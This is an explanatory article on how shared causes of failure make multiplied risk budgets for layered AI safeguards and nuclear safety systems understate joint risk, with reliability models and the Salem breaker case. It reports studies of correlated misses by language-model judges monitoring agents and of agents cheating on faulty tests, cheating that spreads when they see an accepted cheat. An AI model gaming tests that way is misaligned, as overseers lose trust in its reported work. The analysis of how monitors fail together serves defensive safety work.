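# Common-cause failures in AI safeguards and the error they put into multiplied risk budgets

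## What does a multiplied risk budget assume?

A catastrophe budget is the highest probability of catastrophe that a system is allowed over a stated period, such as one in a million per year. Aviation regulators have used such limits since the 1960s. The idea also appears in guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that researchers proposed in 2024. In these approaches, a verifier checks an AI system against a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. The verifier relies on a world model, which describes how the system's actions lead to effects. Absolute proof of safety is seldom available for a system that acts in the open world, so the guarantee is usually a limit on the probability of catastrophe, and somebody has to decide what that limit should be. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, by the computer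 scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the aim as AI that is provably unlikely to take a harmful action, and argues that testing a model for bad behaviour is useful but not enough to achieve this.

A limit on a whole system's risk is hard to check directly, so engineers divide it among components, failure modes or periods (apportionment) and check each share separately. The problem with multiplied budgets starts in the calculation that recombines these shares.

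Suppose an AI agent helps to run a chemical plant, and once a year it proposes an action that would cause a disaster. Three safeguards are meant to stop such actions: a rule check, a second AI model that monitors the first, and a human reviewer. Each has a miss rate of 1 in 100, meaning it fails to stop one in every hundred dangerous actions it checks. A disaster happens only if all three miss the same action. Multiplying the miss rates gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. With one dangerous action a year, that is an average of one disaster every million years, which exactly meets a risk budget of one in a million per year.

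This calculation is appealing because a developer can confirm a miss rate of 1 in 100 with some thousands of test cases, while a direct test of a one-in-a-million rate would need millions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten alignment techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the techniques fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion, but if they always fail under the same conditions, the rate stays at one in ten, worse than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the general rule for layered AI defences, that an attack's chance of success is the product of the layers' miss rates if the layers fail independently. It adds the criticism that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

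### Adding and multiplying

Some parts of a budget only add probabilities, so they don't require failures to be independent. Even when failures share a cause, the sum of their probabilities is never less than the chance that at least one occurs, whereas the product can understate the chance that they all occur together.

Addition applies when any one failure is enough for disaster. For two failures A and B,

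P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term cannot be negative, so the sum P(A) + P(B) can be too high but never too low, however the two failures are related. Multiplication applies when disaster requires every safeguard to fail, and the correct probability then depends on how the failures are related. The table shows both cases for two failures that each have a probability of 1 in 100.

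| | Figure in the budget | True figure if the failures never coincide | True figure if they are independent | True figure if they always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either failure is enough for disaster | 0.02 (sum) | 0.02 | 0.0199 | 0.01 |
| Both must fail for disaster | 0.0001 (product) | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The sum in the upper row overstates the risk by a factor of two at most, while the product in the lower row can understate it by a factor of a hundred. Positive dependence, a tendency of the failures to occur together, makes the sum more cautious and the product less cautious.

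Risks add across periods in the same way as they do across failure modes. If the chance of catastrophe in each year is at most one in a million, the chance over ten years is at most ten in a million, whether or not a bad year makes the next one worse. Yang (2026) points out in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that false alarm rates also add across a stack of safeguards, because any one safeguard can raise a false alarm by itself, while the stack misses a harmful action only if every safeguard misses it. Three safeguards that each stop 2% of harmless actions will together stop at most 6% of them.

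Most real budgets mix the two operations, and civil aviation has the best-known example. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, recounts how British authorities derived the numbers for Concorde. They put the probability of a severe accident at about 1 in a million per flight hour and estimated that a tenth of such accidents came from hazards in the aircraft's systems, which left those systems 1 in 10 million. Checking every hazard against that total proved impractical, so the authorities assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 1 in a billion per flight hour.

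That division only adds probabilities, so it doesn't require the conditions to be unrelated, though it could still go wrong if the list of a hundred were too short. Independence matters when analysts estimate the probability of each condition. The same tradition holds that no single failure, however improbable, should be able to cause a catastrophe. Each catastrophic condition therefore has to involve a combination of failures, and an analyst who wants to show a probability of 1 in a billion will normally multiply the probabilities of those failures. Two redundant channels that each fail with a probability of about 1 in 32,000 in a given hour would reach that figure if their failures were independent. The FAA guidance warns that such independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and asks for specific studies to support it.

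An AI risk budget would be built the same way. A ceiling of 1 in 100,000 per year might be divided equally among ten routes to disaster, each guarded by three safeguards like those at the chemical plant. Each route then appears to meet its share of 1 in a million, and the ten shares add up to the ceiling. But if the safeguards on one route tend to miss the same events, so that its true risk is 1 in 10,000, that route alone exceeds the entire budget tenfold, and adding up the shares would not reveal the error.

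### Independence and the correlation between misses

Independence is a statement about conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. For two safeguards, the joint miss rate, the probability that both miss the same dangerous event, is always

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed).

Two safeguards miss independently if the second misses events that got past the first at the same rate as it misses events in general. A developer who tests each safeguard separately measures only the general rate. The budget requires the second safeguard's miss rate on events the first has already missed, and these may well be harder to catch than average.

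Yang's study shows that the rate at which two safeguards both miss an action can be far from the product of their individual miss rates. The study covers gates that examine each action an AI agent proposes before it runs, and includes 560 actions that the gates should have blocked. Two of the gates were language models acting as judges, and each missed 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5%. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 1.1% of the actions. They both missed 29, or 5.2%, so when one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. When one of these judges was paired with a rule-based gate, the product of their miss rates was 1.4%, close to the observed joint rate of 1.3%.

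A single number, the error correlation or phi, captures the difference. Let X₁ equal 1 when the first safeguard misses a dangerous event and 0 when it stops it, and let X₂ do the same for the second. The average of X₁ over all dangerous events is the miss rate p₁, and the average of X₂ is p₂. The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of the two indicators, the average of their product minus the product of their averages, is therefore

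covariance = joint miss rate − p₁p₂.

Because X₁ takes only the values 0 and 1, it equals its own square, and its variance comes to p₁ − p₁², or p₁(1 − p₁). The same goes for X₂. A correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. Writing that out for phi and rearranging gives

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + phi · √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

This equation is exact. The first term on the right is the figure a multiplied budget uses, and the second is the part it leaves out. For Yang's two judges, the first term is 0.011, the square root is 0.094 and the joint rate is 0.052, so phi is about 0.43.

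For good safeguards, the omitted term can be much larger than the product. With two miss rates of 1 in 100, the product is 0.0001, while the square root in the omitted term is 0.0099, about 99 times as large. A phi of only 0.01, which most researchers would report as no correlation, is therefore enough to double the joint miss rate. Because the joint miss rate cannot be negative, phi for these two safeguards cannot fall below about −0.01, but it can rise to 1.

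Phi can reach 1 only if the two safeguards have equal miss rates, so a moderate value can still mean complete overlap. If one safeguard misses 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10, the largest possible phi is about 0.30, and it means that every miss of the better safeguard is also a miss of the worse one. A value near zero can also be inconclusive. Yang found phi close to zero for the rule-based gate paired with each of four judges, but the samples were too small to rule out a meaningful association, and a formal test for equivalence to independence failed. Yang therefore reports that the study detected no coupling between those gates but did not establish independence.

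With three safeguards, knowing the pairwise correlations exactly does not determine the joint miss rate. Suppose the chemical plant has 10,000 dangerous events. All three safeguards miss one of them, and each safeguard also misses 99 others that the other two both stop. Each safeguard then misses 100 events in 10,000, the required 1 in 100. Each pair misses exactly one event together, as independence predicts, so all three values of phi are zero. Yet all three safeguards miss together once in 10,000 events, not once in a million as the budget assumed. Multiplying the three rates is valid only if the third safeguard's miss rate also stays the same when the first two have both missed, which a developer cannot check by testing safeguards only in pairs.

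### Common causes and cascades

One reason safeguards can miss together is common-cause failure, in which two or more components fail because of one shared cause. At the chemical plant, all three safeguards might read the agent's proposed action from the same log. If the log leaves out the dangerous step, the rule check, the monitoring model and the human reviewer will all approve the action, even though each worked properly with the information it had. Engineers call the log a coupling factor because it exposes several components to the same cause. A shared design, procedure, base model or prompt can also be a coupling factor.

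*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, sets out a simple scheme for two protective barriers. Let q_cc be the probability that a common cause defeats both barriers when they are needed, and let q₁ and q₂ be their failure probabilities when no common cause is at work. If the remaining failures are independent, then

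P(both fail) = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) q₁q₂.

If q₁ and q₂ are each 1 in 100 and q_cc is 1 in 1,000, the result is about 0.0011, and the common cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of it. Cutting either barrier's failure probability tenfold would lower the total only to about 0.0010. Reliability engineers' standard measure of the shared part is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also makes the rest of its group fail.

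In a cascade, by contrast, one failure causes the next. For example, the monitoring model wrongly marks an action as safe, and the human reviewer approves it because of the mark. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in teams of AI agents, where one agent produces an error and the next accepts it as valid input and builds on it.

Vaid (2026) produced cascades of this kind experimentally in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty and could be passed only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The agents were workers, not safeguards, so the figures don't directly measure miss rates, but they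 show how strongly one failure can raise the probability of another when the second agent can see the first failure. Susceptibility varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The two mechanisms cannot be distinguished from joint failure figures alone, because phi measures only how often misses coincide. Separating them takes an experiment that removes the channel between the components. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) comes close to such an experiment. Two agents running on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions, and both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Some of that could be a cascade where one agent handed its work to the other. But the association also appeared when the agents received the mission separately and never saw each other's output,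 which a cascade cannot explain. How much each mechanism contributed in the handoff case remains unknown.

A developer needs different fixes for a cascade and a common cause. Hiding the monitor's verdict from the human reviewer until the reviewer has decided would break the cascade at the chemical plant, but it would do nothing about the incomplete log. A second log from a separate source would address the common cause, but the reviewer would be just as inclined to trust the monitor. Catching the first failure doesn't always end a cascade either. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected.

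## How do engineers calculate failures that share a cause?

In the early 1970s, US regulators wanted to know how likely a nuclear reactor was to melt down, but they had no record of such accidents from which to calculate a rate. The Atomic Energy Commission therefore ordered a study to calculate the likelihood from the failure rates of pumps, valves and switches. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine, of the Commission's staff, directed the project, which took three years and cost $3 million. The Reactor Safety Study, better known by its report number, WASH-1400, came out in 1975.

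The team's main tool was the fault tree, which Bell Laboratories had developed in 1961 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to the component failures that could produce it. The analyst adds probabilities at an OR gate, where any one failure is enough, and multiplies them at an AND gate, where all the failures must happen. Reactors depend heavily on duplicate safety equipment, so their fault trees contain many AND gates, and a shared cause can make the multiplied probability wrong at any of them.

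The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) covered these failures in Appendix IV, where it called them common-mode failures and estimated their probabilities with a rule for choosing a value between a lower and an upper bound. Critics found this part of the study unconvincing. *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, a NASA paper by Stott, Britton and colleagues that compares nuclear and aerospace practice, quotes Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation, who called the validity of the procedure "extremely weak".

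Others also criticized the study harshly. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in 1975, limited data had made the calculations uncertain, yet the executive summary gave very low accident probabilities with great assurance. In 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. The reviewers praised the method but thought the stated error bounds were far too narrow and, according to the same history, called some of the calculations "indefensible". The NRC accepted the findings and told its staff to use the technique with caution. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 soon revived interest in the original study, which had identified weaknesses of the kind that led to the accident.

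### The beta-factor model

The engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simpler treatment of shared causes, the beta-factor model, in the same year WASH-1400 appeared. The model needs only one number beyond the failure probability of a single component, and it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in many industries.

Suppose a reactor has n identical pumps, any one of which can supply enough cooling water. Each pump fails to start with probability p. The model divides that probability into two parts:

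- βp, the probability of a failure whose cause disables every pump in the group;
- (1 − β)p, the probability of a failure confined to that pump.

All the pumps can fail together in two ways. A shared cause can disable them all, with probability βp, or each pump can fail separately on the same occasion. The separate failures are independent, so their probabilities multiply to ((1 − β)p)ⁿ. Either way is enough for the group to fail, so the analyst adds them:

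P(all n fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The sum is approximate only because it ignores the tiny chance that both things happen at once.

If two pumps each have a failure probability p of 0.001 and β is 0.05, one pump failure in twenty has a shared cause. The probability that both fail from a shared cause is 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. The probability that both fail separately is 0.00095 × 0.00095, or about 0.0000009. The total is about 5 in 100,000, whereas multiplying p by p gives 1 in a million. The total is about fifty times the product, even though 95% of pump failures have no shared cause.

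Adding more pumps hardly helps. A third pump reduces the separate term to less than one in a billion, but it leaves the shared term where it was:

| Number of pumps | If failures were independent | With β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 5.09 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 5.00 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 5.00 in 100,000 |

The result can never fall below βp, however many pumps the plant installs, so redundancy can improve on a single pump by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 20 here. To get below that floor, the designer has to make the individual pumps more reliable or reduce the share of their failures that have a common cause. Cutting β from 0.05 to 0.01 would lower the two-pump failure probability to about 1.1 in 100,000, which no number of extra pumps could achieve with β at 0.05.

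The beta factor is also closely related to the error correlation, phi. For two components with the same failure probability, substituting the beta-factor formula into the earlier equation for phi gives

phi ≈ (βp + (1 − β)²p² − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

When p is small, the terms in p² are negligible and phi is almost equal to β. For the two pumps above, phi is 0.04995. A phi of 0.05 between two good safeguards therefore means roughly the same as a beta factor of 0.05. About one miss in twenty is shared, so a second safeguard reduces the miss rate by a factor of 20 at most.

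### Which causes go into the parameter

The model treats β as a given number and does not describe the causes behind it. To reduce β, engineers need to know why a component failed and why the same thing happened to its neighbours. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lectures on risk assessment, distinguishes the root cause from the coupling factor. The root cause is the most basic cause of a component's failure, and correcting it would prevent a recurrence. The coupling factor explains why the other components failed too.

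NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's 1998 guide to modelling common-cause failures, illustrates the difference between a root cause and a coupling factor with two relief valves that both fail because of wrong calibration. The calibration error is the root cause, and it would explain the failure of either valve on its own. The coupling factor is the reason both valves had the error, such as a technician who set them both or a faulty procedure that two technicians followed.

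Different remedies lower p and β. Better training makes calibration errors rarer, which lowers p. Having different people calibrate the two valves, from separately written instructions, may leave errors just as frequent, but each error will then usually disable one valve instead of two. This lowers β, though testing a single valve would show no improvement.

Rausand remarks that looking for coupling factors amounts to looking for similarities. The usual ones include a shared design, procedure, hardware, software, maintenance staff, environment or location. The failures don't have to be simultaneous. If the air in a production room becomes humid, all the gas detectors in it become more likely to fail, but they may do so weeks apart. They could still all be out of action when gas escapes, so definitions of common-cause failure usually specify a time window, such as the interval between two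 inspections.

Analysts do not leave every shared cause to β. When they can identify one and estimate its probability, they draw it in the fault tree as an event of its own. Rausand gives the example of two pressure sensors that should detect high pressure in a vessel. Both sensors are connected to the vessel through one tap, which solids can block, and staff may calibrate both wrongly. The tree therefore has an OR gate at the top, under which stand the blocked tap, the wrong calibration and an AND gate for two separate sensor failures. If the tap is blocked on 1 occasion in 10,000, the calibration is wrong on 1 in 20,000 and each sensor fails by itself on 1 in 1,000, the probability of missing high pressure is about

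0.0001 + 0.00005 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000151.

The two shared causes account for more than 99% of the risk. The tree also helps the designer decide what to fix, because it shows that fitting a second tap would remove two-thirds of the risk.

Causes that analysts commonly draw this way include loss of electric power or cooling, equipment that several components share, particular human errors, and events such as floods and lightning. Dependencies in which one component needs another's output also belong in the tree. The incomplete log at the chemical plant would be an event of this kind.

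Other shared causes are too numerous to list, or nobody has thought of them. Analysts cover these with a parameter such as β, which they estimate from past failures. If they draw a cause in the tree, they must leave its events out of the estimate of β, or they will count the same failures twice. The parameter can allow for a cause that nobody could have named in advance, as long as similar causes produced failures in the record. But designers can't use it to work out which change would help. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a newer approach that tries to narrow this gap by building the causes of failure into the parameters.

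### When a shared cause disables only part of the group

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables the whole group. With two pumps this is true by definition, because a cause that disables only one is not shared. With three pumps, a shared cause might disable only two, and most later models were developed to allow for this.

To compare them, suppose a plant has called on a group of three pumps 100,000 times, and its engineers have sorted the failures by cause into 291 events. In 285 of these events a single pump failed, in 3 a shared cause disabled two pumps, and in 3 a shared cause disabled all three. Individual pump failures total 285 + (3 × 2) + (3 × 3), or 300. The pumps had 300,000 opportunities to fail, so p is 0.001, as before. Of the 300 pump failures, 15 had a shared cause, so β is 0.05.

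**The basic parameter model** assigns a separate probability to each possible event. With pumps A, B and C there are seven: A, B or C fails alone; A and B, A and C, or B and C fail from a shared cause; or a shared cause disables all three. Estimating seven probabilities takes a lot of data, so analysts usually assume that the pumps are interchangeable. Three numbers are then enough:

- Q₁, the probability that a particular pump fails alone. There were 285 such events spread over three pumps, or 95 each, so Q₁ is 95 in 100,000.
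- Q₂, the probability that a shared cause disables a particular pair and no other pump. There were 3 such events spread over three pairs, so Q₂ is 1 in 100,000.
- Q₃, the probability that a shared cause disables all three, which is 3 in 100,000.

Any one pump belongs to two pairs, so its total failure probability is p = Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃, which again gives 0.001.

All three pumps can fail through three separate failures, through a shared failure of one pair combined with a separate failure of the remaining pump, or through one cause that disables them all:

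P(all three fail) ≈ Q₁³ + 3Q₁Q₂ + Q₃ ≈ 30 in a million.

If the reactor needs two pumps, the group fails as soon as any two are lost. Stott and colleagues derive the probability for this arrangement:

P(at least two fail) ≈ 3Q₁² + 3Q₂ + Q₃ ≈ 63 in a million.

The beta-factor model, with β = 0.05, would give 50 in a million for the loss of all three pumps and 53 in a million for the loss of at least two. The first figure is too high because the model treats every shared failure as the loss of all three pumps, and the second is too low because the model combines several partial failures into fewer total ones. Whether the model overestimates the risk therefore depends on how many failures the system can tolerate.

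It is reasonable to treat three identical pumps as interchangeable, but less so the chemical plant's rule check, AI monitor and human reviewer. The monitor and the reviewer may share more misses than either shares with the rule check. A single Q₂ for every pair would hide this difference, so an analyst would have to go back to separate probabilities for each combination.

**The multiple Greek letter model** describes the same three probabilities as a chain of fractions. Here β is the fraction of a pump's failures whose cause also disables at least one other pump, and γ is the fraction of those whose cause disables at least two others. In the record, 15 of the 300 pump failures had a shared cause, and 9 of those 15 belonged to events that disabled all three pumps. So β is 0.05 and γ is 0.6, which gives

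Q₃ = βγp = 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.001 = 3 in 100,000.

The remaining shared failures have probability β(1 − γ)p, and because each pump belongs to two pairs, Q₂ is half of that, or 1 in 100,000. A fourth pump would need another parameter, δ, for the fraction that extends to a third neighbour. Setting γ to 1 gives the beta-factor model again.

**The alpha-factor model** counts events instead of individual pump failures. The alpha factor αₖ is the fraction of failure events that involve exactly k components. In the record, α₁ is 285/291, or 0.979, while α₂ and α₃ are each 3/291, or 0.0103. The practical advantage, Stott and colleagues explain, is that an analyst can calculate these fractions from failure events alone. Industry databases record failures but not how many times plants called on the equipment successfully, and the other parameters depend on an estimate of that number.

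To recover the probabilities, the analyst combines the alpha factors with p. If all the pumps are tested together, the formula is

Qₖ = (k / c) × (αₖ / αₜ) × p,

where αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃ is the average number of pumps per failure event, and c is the number of groups of size k that contain a given pump. For three pumps, c is 1, 2 and 1 for k = 1, 2 and 3. The formula gives Q₃ = 3 × 0.0103 / 1.031 × 0.001, which is 3 in 100,000 once more.

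### Why the testing schedule affects the answer

That formula applies only to non-staggered testing, in which staff test the whole group in one session. In staggered testing, they test one component at a time at different points in the interval, and test the others immediately only if that one fails. US plants stagger tests of emergency diesel generators so that some backup power is always available.

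The test schedule changes how many chances each kind of failure has to appear in the record. Suppose staff test pumps A, B and C at separate times in each round. They can discover a failure confined to pump A only when they test A, a shared failure of A and B when they test either pump, and a shared failure of all three at any of the tests. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, sets out these counts and shows that an event involving k components has k times as many chances to appear as it would if the whole group were tested once.

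If the 291 events had been recorded over 100,000 rounds of staggered tests, the 3 total failures would therefore have come from 300,000 chances. Q₃ would be 1 in 100,000, a third of the earlier figure, even though the events are the same.

For a group of two, the conversion to the beta factor is short:

- non-staggered testing: β = 2α₂ / (1 + α₂);
- staggered testing: β = α₂.

Suppose 1 failure event in 100 involves both components, so that α₂ is 0.01. In non-staggered testing, those 100 events contain 101 component failures, of which 2 are shared, so β is 2/101, or about 0.02. In staggered testing, the shared failure has twice as many chances to appear, so it counts for half as much and β is 0.01. Using the wrong formula therefore makes β about twice or half what it should be.

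Stott and colleagues argue that alpha factors depend on the testing schedule, contrary to what analysts believed for years, and that the mistake has consequences outside the nuclear industry. NASA's Constellation programme required its engineers to follow the method of NUREG/CR-5485, and the generic factors for that method came from nuclear plant data. Spacecraft calculations could therefore include assumptions about how nuclear plants test their pumps. Degonish notes that failure records generally do not state which testing schedule a plant used, which makes the problem hard to correct afterwards.

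### Modelling the shared cause as a shock

The models so far describe only how often failures of each size occur. The binomial failure rate model, which William Vesely introduced in 1977, adds a simple mechanism that produces them. Shocks strike the group at random, and each shock disables each component with the same probability, ρ, independently of the other components. Components can also fail by themselves between shocks.

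Let s be the probability that a shock is present when the plant calls on the pumps. A shock disables all three with probability ρ³, and it disables a particular pair while sparing the third with probability ρ²(1 − ρ). Therefore

Q₃ = sρ³ and Q₂ = sρ²(1 − ρ).

Dividing Q₃ by Q₂ gives ρ/(1 − ρ). In the record, Q₃ is three times Q₂, so ρ is 0.75 and s is about 7.1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 demands, the model implies about seven shocks, of which three disabled all the pumps, three disabled two and one disabled a single pump. It also implies an average of 0.1 shocks that disabled none.

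Nobody can check the last two figures against failure records. A shock that disables only one pump looks like an ordinary failure, and a shock that disables none leaves no trace, so analysts cannot read the shock rate directly from failure data, as Stott and colleagues point out. The model's advantage is that it needs only three parameters for a group of any size, while the alpha-factor model needs another for each added component.

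Fitted to the same record, the models compare as follows. The last two columns give failures per million demands.

| Model | Parameters | All three pumps fail | At least two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | p = 0.001 | 0.001 | 3 |
| Beta factor | p = 0.001, β = 0.05 | 50 | 53 |
| Basic parameter | Q₁ = 0.00095, Q₂ = 0.00001, Q₃ = 0.00003 | 30 | 63 |
| Multiple Greek letter | p = 0.001, β = 0.05, γ = 0.6 | 30 | 63 |
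| Alpha factor | p = 0.001, α₁ = 0.979, α₂ = α₃ = 0.0103 | 30 | 63 |
| Binomial failure rate | separate failures 0.00095, s = 0.000071, ρ = 0.75 | 30 | 63 |

The last four models agree because each has enough parameters to reproduce a record of three pumps. Their predictions differ when an analyst applies them to a larger group. In the binomial model, every extra pump has a one-in-four chance of surviving a shock, so the probability of losing them all keeps falling, from about 22 in a million with four pumps to 4 in a million with ten, instead of levelling off at βp.

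The model achieves this by assuming that the pumps fail independently of each other once a shock occurs. That may be reasonable for vibration that shakes each pump a little differently, but not for a flood that submerges the pump room. Adding a second kind of shock, a lethal one that always disables the whole group, restores a minimum probability of total failure however many pumps there are. Engineers can't tell from a record of three pumps which version of the model is right for a group of ten.

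### What measurements of pairs leave open

Measuring how often pairs of components fail together also does not determine how often three or more do, as the earlier example of 10,000 dangerous events showed. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, October 2026) gives an idea of how much the rate for larger groups can vary. It compares six models of simultaneous failure, each adjusted to have the same pairwise beta factor, defined there as the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables one particular other component. The six models would look identical to anyone who observed only two components at a time.

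The models differed widely for larger groups. Lagos and Ávila calculated the average number of components, out of 30, that fail the first time anything fails. Across the models, this average ranged from 1.05 to 1.91 with a pairwise beta factor of 5%, and from 1.94 to 15 with a factor of 50%.

The lethal-shock model, which is the beta-factor model applied to the whole group, gave the lowest averages. The highest came from a version of the binomial model in which every failure comes from a shock. The lethal-shock average is low because most failures in that model involve a single component. The model is still not the more optimistic of the two, since each of its shocks disables every component. In the binomial version, several components often fail together, but rarely all of them.

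In the lethal-shock model with three components, a fraction β of each component's failures disables all three. The formulas that Lagos and Ávila give for the binomial version imply a fraction of β². With β at 5%, these fractions are 1 in 20 and 1 in 400, so the probability of a total shared failure differs by a factor of 20, even though both models give the same probability that any two components fail together. Each additional component multiplies this difference by another 20.

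The three pumps show where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose the engineers had observed only pumps A and B. They would have found that a shared cause disabled both on 4 occasions in 100,000, but not that C also failed on three of those occasions. To get the probability of losing all three to a shared cause, they would have to multiply this rate by the probability that C fails too when a shared cause has disabled A and B. That second probability is ρ in the binomial model, and the data on A and B don't determine it. With p at 0.001, it could be anything from 0.04, if shocks cause every failure, to 1, if every shock is lethal. The probability of losing all three pumps could therefore be anywhere from 1.6 to 40 in a million. In the full record, it is 30 in a million. Observing A and C or B and C as well would not have narrowed the range, because those pairs have the same joint rate.

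The same range applies to three AI safeguards that each miss 1 dangerous event in 1,000, with a phi of 0.04 for every pair. Models outside this family could give a joint miss rate below that range. To narrow the range, engineers would have to test all three safeguards together, and even a large test would yield little data. At these rates, a given pair would both miss only about four of 100,000 dangerous events, which leaves only about four chances to see whether the third misses too.

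## How large is the shared fraction in real plants?

On 22 February 1983, operators were starting up Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey when the water level in its steam generators dropped too far. The protection system sent a signal to shut down the reactor, but both reactor trip breakers stayed closed. These two circuit breakers were wired in series and carried the power that held the control rods out of the core. If either had opened, the rods would have dropped and stopped the reaction.

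The operators had seen the level falling and shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. Staff then investigated the manual shutdown but overlooked the breaker failure. On 25 February, with the reactor at 12% of full power, both breakers failed again, and this time the operators took 25 seconds to intervene. *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983) states that the company discovered the first failure only on 26 February, when questions from NRC inspectors led it to re-examine a computer printout.

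Each breaker had two devices that could open it. An undervoltage attachment released a latch when it lost power, and a shunt coil opened the breaker when it received power. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage attachments, and both of their latches had stuck. The manual control worked because it also operated the shunt coils.

NRC inspectors found dirt, worn latch surfaces, too little lubricant and corrosion from improper lubrication a month earlier. They thought these problems had combined to cause the failures. They considered wear from frequent use the most probable cause and thought new attachments would have worked. The coupling factor was maintenance. Salem had no maintenance procedure for the breakers and had done no preventive maintenance on them since installation. In January 1983, after a breaker failed at Unit 2, staff cleaned and lubricated the attachments on all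 the Unit 1 breakers, but they did not follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations, and the work orders classed the job as not safety-related. NRC's *Issue 75*, the agency's summary of the case, also attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance. Both breakers had opened correctly on 20 February, two days before they first failed together.

The standard model in a later NRC risk analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, gives the first breaker train a failure probability of 0.0015, and the second a probability of 0.19 if the first has already failed. Both therefore fail on about 1 demand in 3,500. Assuming the two failures were independent, each with probability 0.0015, would give 1 in 440,000, which is too low by a factor of about 130. For the Salem events, the analysts treated both trains as failed and assumed that operators would fail to shut the reactor down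 by hand one time in ten, which gave a core damage probability of 2.3 in 1,000 for each event.

After Salem, the NRC required plants with similar designs to connect the automatic signal to the shunt coils as well. Its task force also proposed a diverse shutdown system, one that works on a different principle. According to an NRC record, W. Kerr asked at a meeting of the agency's advisory committee how this would fix a failure caused by poor maintenance and poor management. A second device of a different kind protects against a sticking latch, but mistakes by the same maintenance staff can disable both. The NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights* (2003), a review of circuit-breaker failures, includes a 1984 event in which four of eight shunt devices were out of action because staff had not restored them properly after a test.

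### From a few percent of failures to most of the risk

Salem is a single case. The NRC's modelling guide, NUREG/CR-5485, works through an example of an auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to a reactor's steam generators when the normal supply fails. Common-cause terms make up more than 93% of the whole system's unavailability, the probability that it does not work when needed.

According to the guide, leaving those terms out would produce an error of about a factor of 100. The guide's table supports a smaller figure. Independent failures contribute 6.5% of the total, so an analyst who counted only those would get a result about 15 times too low. Most of that 6.5% comes from the rupture of a single tank, which has no backup, so its estimate involves no multiplication. Without the tank's contribution, the result would be about 70 times too low, which is closer to the error for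 the redundant parts of the system.

As with the two pumps earlier, shared causes can account for most of a system's risk even if they cause only a small fraction of each component's failures.

### Current US estimates

Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures for the NRC and updates its estimates every five years. For failures to start in a group of two motor-driven pumps, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an alpha factor of 0.0107, which means that about 1 failure event in 93 disables both pumps. The equivalent beta factor is 2.1% if staff test the pumps together and 1.1% if they stagger the tests. A second pump can therefore reduce the probability of failure by a factor of at most 47 with simultaneous tests and 93 with staggered ones.

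Other equipment has much higher values. The table gives some of the estimates from *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), which draws on failures from 2006 to 2020.

| Equipment and failure | Share of failure events that disable both of two | Share that disable all of three |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling screens, clogged in extreme conditions | 15.3% | 6.1% |
| Service water strainers, clogged | 7.0% | 1.6% |
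| Auxiliary feedwater air-operated valves, fail to open | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Auxiliary feedwater motor-driven pumps, fail to start | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Power-operated relief valves, fail to open | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| All motor-driven pumps, fail to start | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Travelling screens are moving meshes that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. A storm that washes weed into the intake will reach all of them at once, so their place at the top of the list is unsurprising. Motor-driven pumps in the auxiliary feedwater system have more than three times the shared fraction of motor-driven pumps in general, which is harder to explain. An estimate for a type of component may therefore not suit a particular use of it.

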